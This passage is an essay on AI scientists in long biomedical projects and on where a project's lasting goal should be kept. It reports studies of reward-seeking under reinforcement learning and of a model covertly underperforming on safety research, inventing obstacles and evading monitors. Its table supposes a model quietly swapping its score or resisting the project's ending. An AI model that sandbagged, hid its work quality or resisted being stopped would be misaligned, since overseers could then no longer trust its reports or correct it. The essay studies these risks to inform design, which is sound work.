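Zitnik and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, explain why open-ended research would be a harder test than the published campaigns. In mathematics and programming, software can often check a candidate answer instantly and at almost no cost, so a system can generate huge numbers of candidates and keep the best. In biomedicine, each test is slow and costly and gives only part of the answer. An AI scientist would have to reason over days to months and learn from sparse, delayed and noisy feedback. Zitnik and colleagues describe the evidence for a complete loop, from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis, as "still often anecdotal".

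Unreliable feedback can make a search much longer. Suppose a project starts with 1,000 equally likely hypotheses, and each test can split the remaining ones in half. Ten perfect tests are enough to find the right one. If each test gives the wrong answer 20 per cent of the time, it provides at most 0.28 bits of information instead of one, so the project needs about 36 tests on average, even with the best possible choice of tests. At two weeks per test, run one after another, the search takes about 72 weeks instead of 20.

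Over 72 weeks, staff may leave, a newer model may replace the old one, and the research question may change. Something has to keep the work going in a useful direction despite these changes.

Published campaigns show that a long project does not by itself require software with a lasting goal. The Boston optimiser ran for two years and restarted its calculation from the data each time. But it always had a number to raise, and people changed that number when it became misleading. A-Lab's target was a yield threshold, and GPT-5's was a cost per gram. These campaigns are good evidence about choosing experiments, recovering from faults and keeping records when the target is known, but poor evidence about choosing a target when no measurement can settle the matter.

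A model may not need its own goal to detect when a score has become misleading. The project record can state a broad purpose as well as a score, and a model called once a month could check whether the score still serves that purpose. No published campaign shows whether this would work over a long project. A fair test would give one model the full record at regular intervals and let another keep its own continuous memory, then compare how soon each flagged that the score had become misleading.

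In Zitnik and colleagues' own proposal, records and people provide the continuity. AI would keep reviewing the hypotheses against new results and maintain a record linking each result to the hypothesis behind it. Scientists would choose which experiments to pursue.

### Can training create a goal that outlasts the task?

A model may acquire a lasting goal in training and keep it even if every task starts in a fresh session. Bengio and colleagues describe two ways this could happen. A model that learns to imitate human writing may learn to imitate human drives, such as self-preservation. Further training that rewards answers for their effect on evaluators may teach it to influence people.

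The restart test used so far therefore leaves the source of continuity unclear. If a fresh copy of a model carries on as before from the stored record, the continuity may come from the record or from a tendency that every copy shares. Researchers could separate these explanations by giving the same record to a model with different training, or by changing the stated objective and checking whether any of the model's behaviour stays the same.

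Højmark and colleagues did something close to the second test in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026). They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single reinforcement learning run, with no safety training, and taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Versions from later in the run did what the grader wanted more often.

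The result is good evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a model to satisfy whatever scores it, and it gives some support to Soares's claim that training can produce a goal other than the intended one. It does not show that a model schemes across sessions to get reward, or that a released model with safety training would behave the same way. A laboratory should still take the result seriously, because a model that tends to satisfy its grader might report a good X-ray match, which the score rewards, and leave out that a known compound fits equally well, which a scientist would want to know.

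In December 2026, van der Weij and colleagues published *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, a mathematical framework for how traits spread during this kind of training. It predicts that, with the same total amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. For example, if a model trains on 100 kinds of task instead of one, a trick that works only in chemistry gets a hundredth of the practice, but working out what the grader rewards can help in every task. The prediction is relevant to AI scientists because developers would probably want to train them on many kinds of research. However, it does not show that any particular AI scientist has acquired a lasting goal.

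OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) describes a model whose performance depended on the stated purpose of its work. On matched coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra completed about 10 per cent of the graded items when the work was described as safety research and about 16 per cent when it was described as capabilities research. It did not say that it was doing worse work. Staff had also seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

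The gap grew during reinforcement learning and was associated with the model's ethical doubts, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause. Many of the tasks were questionable, such as teaching models to evade monitors, and OpenAI says that openly refusing them would arguably have been right. The model may therefore have reacted afresh to each task's description, so the result does not show that it had a plan to obstruct safety research. The result does show that a model can have a consistent tendency that did not come from its instructions and that persists across sessions.

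A similar tendency would be very hard to detect in a slow laboratory. A researcher needs about 490 independent trials under each description to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 10 and 16 per cent at the usual 5 per cent significance level. That is practical for coding tasks but not for experiments that take two weeks each. Even in code, OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour. If a model designed weaker experiments for a toxicology project because the project conflicted with its values, and did so without disclosing it, the results would look much like the ordinary failures of difficult research.

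None of these three studies tested models in a physical laboratory. Together, they make it plausible that training can create tendencies that outlast a task, but they do not establish whether these tendencies form one stable goal. They also give reason to doubt that such goals would make a system persist at research without drawbacks, because the tendencies they found or predicted did not reliably serve what the user wanted.

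### Where a lasting goal could sit

A designer can try to put a project's lasting goal in the model, in the stored record, or with people, and the choice matters most when something changes.

| What happens | Goal in the model | Goal in the record | Goal with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| A newer model replaces the old one | The goal may change without anyone noticing | The new model reads the same goal | People keep the goal |
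| Someone wrongly alters the record | The model might notice and object | The software follows the altered goal | Someone can correct it, if they look |
| The lead researcher leaves | The model keeps the goal | Unwritten reasons disappear | The goal may leave too |
| The score stops serving its purpose | The model might propose a better one, or quietly adopt it | The software keeps using the score unless the record gives a reason to question it | Someone can change the score |
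| The institution ends the project | The model might treat this as an obstacle | Staff close the campaign | Staff stop work |

A goal trained into the model would be most useful where the record is incomplete. The model could remember a doubt about a reagent, notice an opportunity nobody had asked it to look for, and keep working towards the purpose when the instructions ran out. But people cannot read or edit a trained goal as they can a line of text. They would have to infer it from the model's behaviour, which might change when the model met a new kind of problem. A review posted below Soares's essay suggests that a model could pursue a distant goal and also want to act with integrity, with integrity taking priority when the two conflict. That is possible in principle, but a laboratory would need a way to check that its model had these priorities.

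A goal in the record is much easier to inspect, copy and change than one held in the model, and it remains when the model is replaced. The main drawback is that the software may follow it too literally. Records also omit things that seemed obvious to the people who wrote them. Anyone who can edit the objective can redirect the laboratory, and so can the model if it has permission to edit it.

People can decide that a project is no longer worth doing and answer for that decision. Drexler argues that their judgement is part of what makes a design good, since the aim is to make something people want. But people are slow, need sleep and change jobs. They can also lose the skill to check the software. Gwern describes how this happened in chess played by teams of humans and computers. Human players once helped their teams a good deal by choosing among the computer's suggested moves, but by about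 2007, teams were increasingly losing because of human mistakes.

For now, the goal of a project lasting months seems best kept in the project's record and with the people involved. The record would need to state the purpose, the current measure of success, why that measure is a reasonable guide to the purpose, and what evidence would count against using it. A model could check these statements regularly and propose changes, which people would approve or reject. This need not require much human work. If a project produces one result every two weeks, spending an hour reviewing the purpose after each result would take less than one per cent of the elapsed time.
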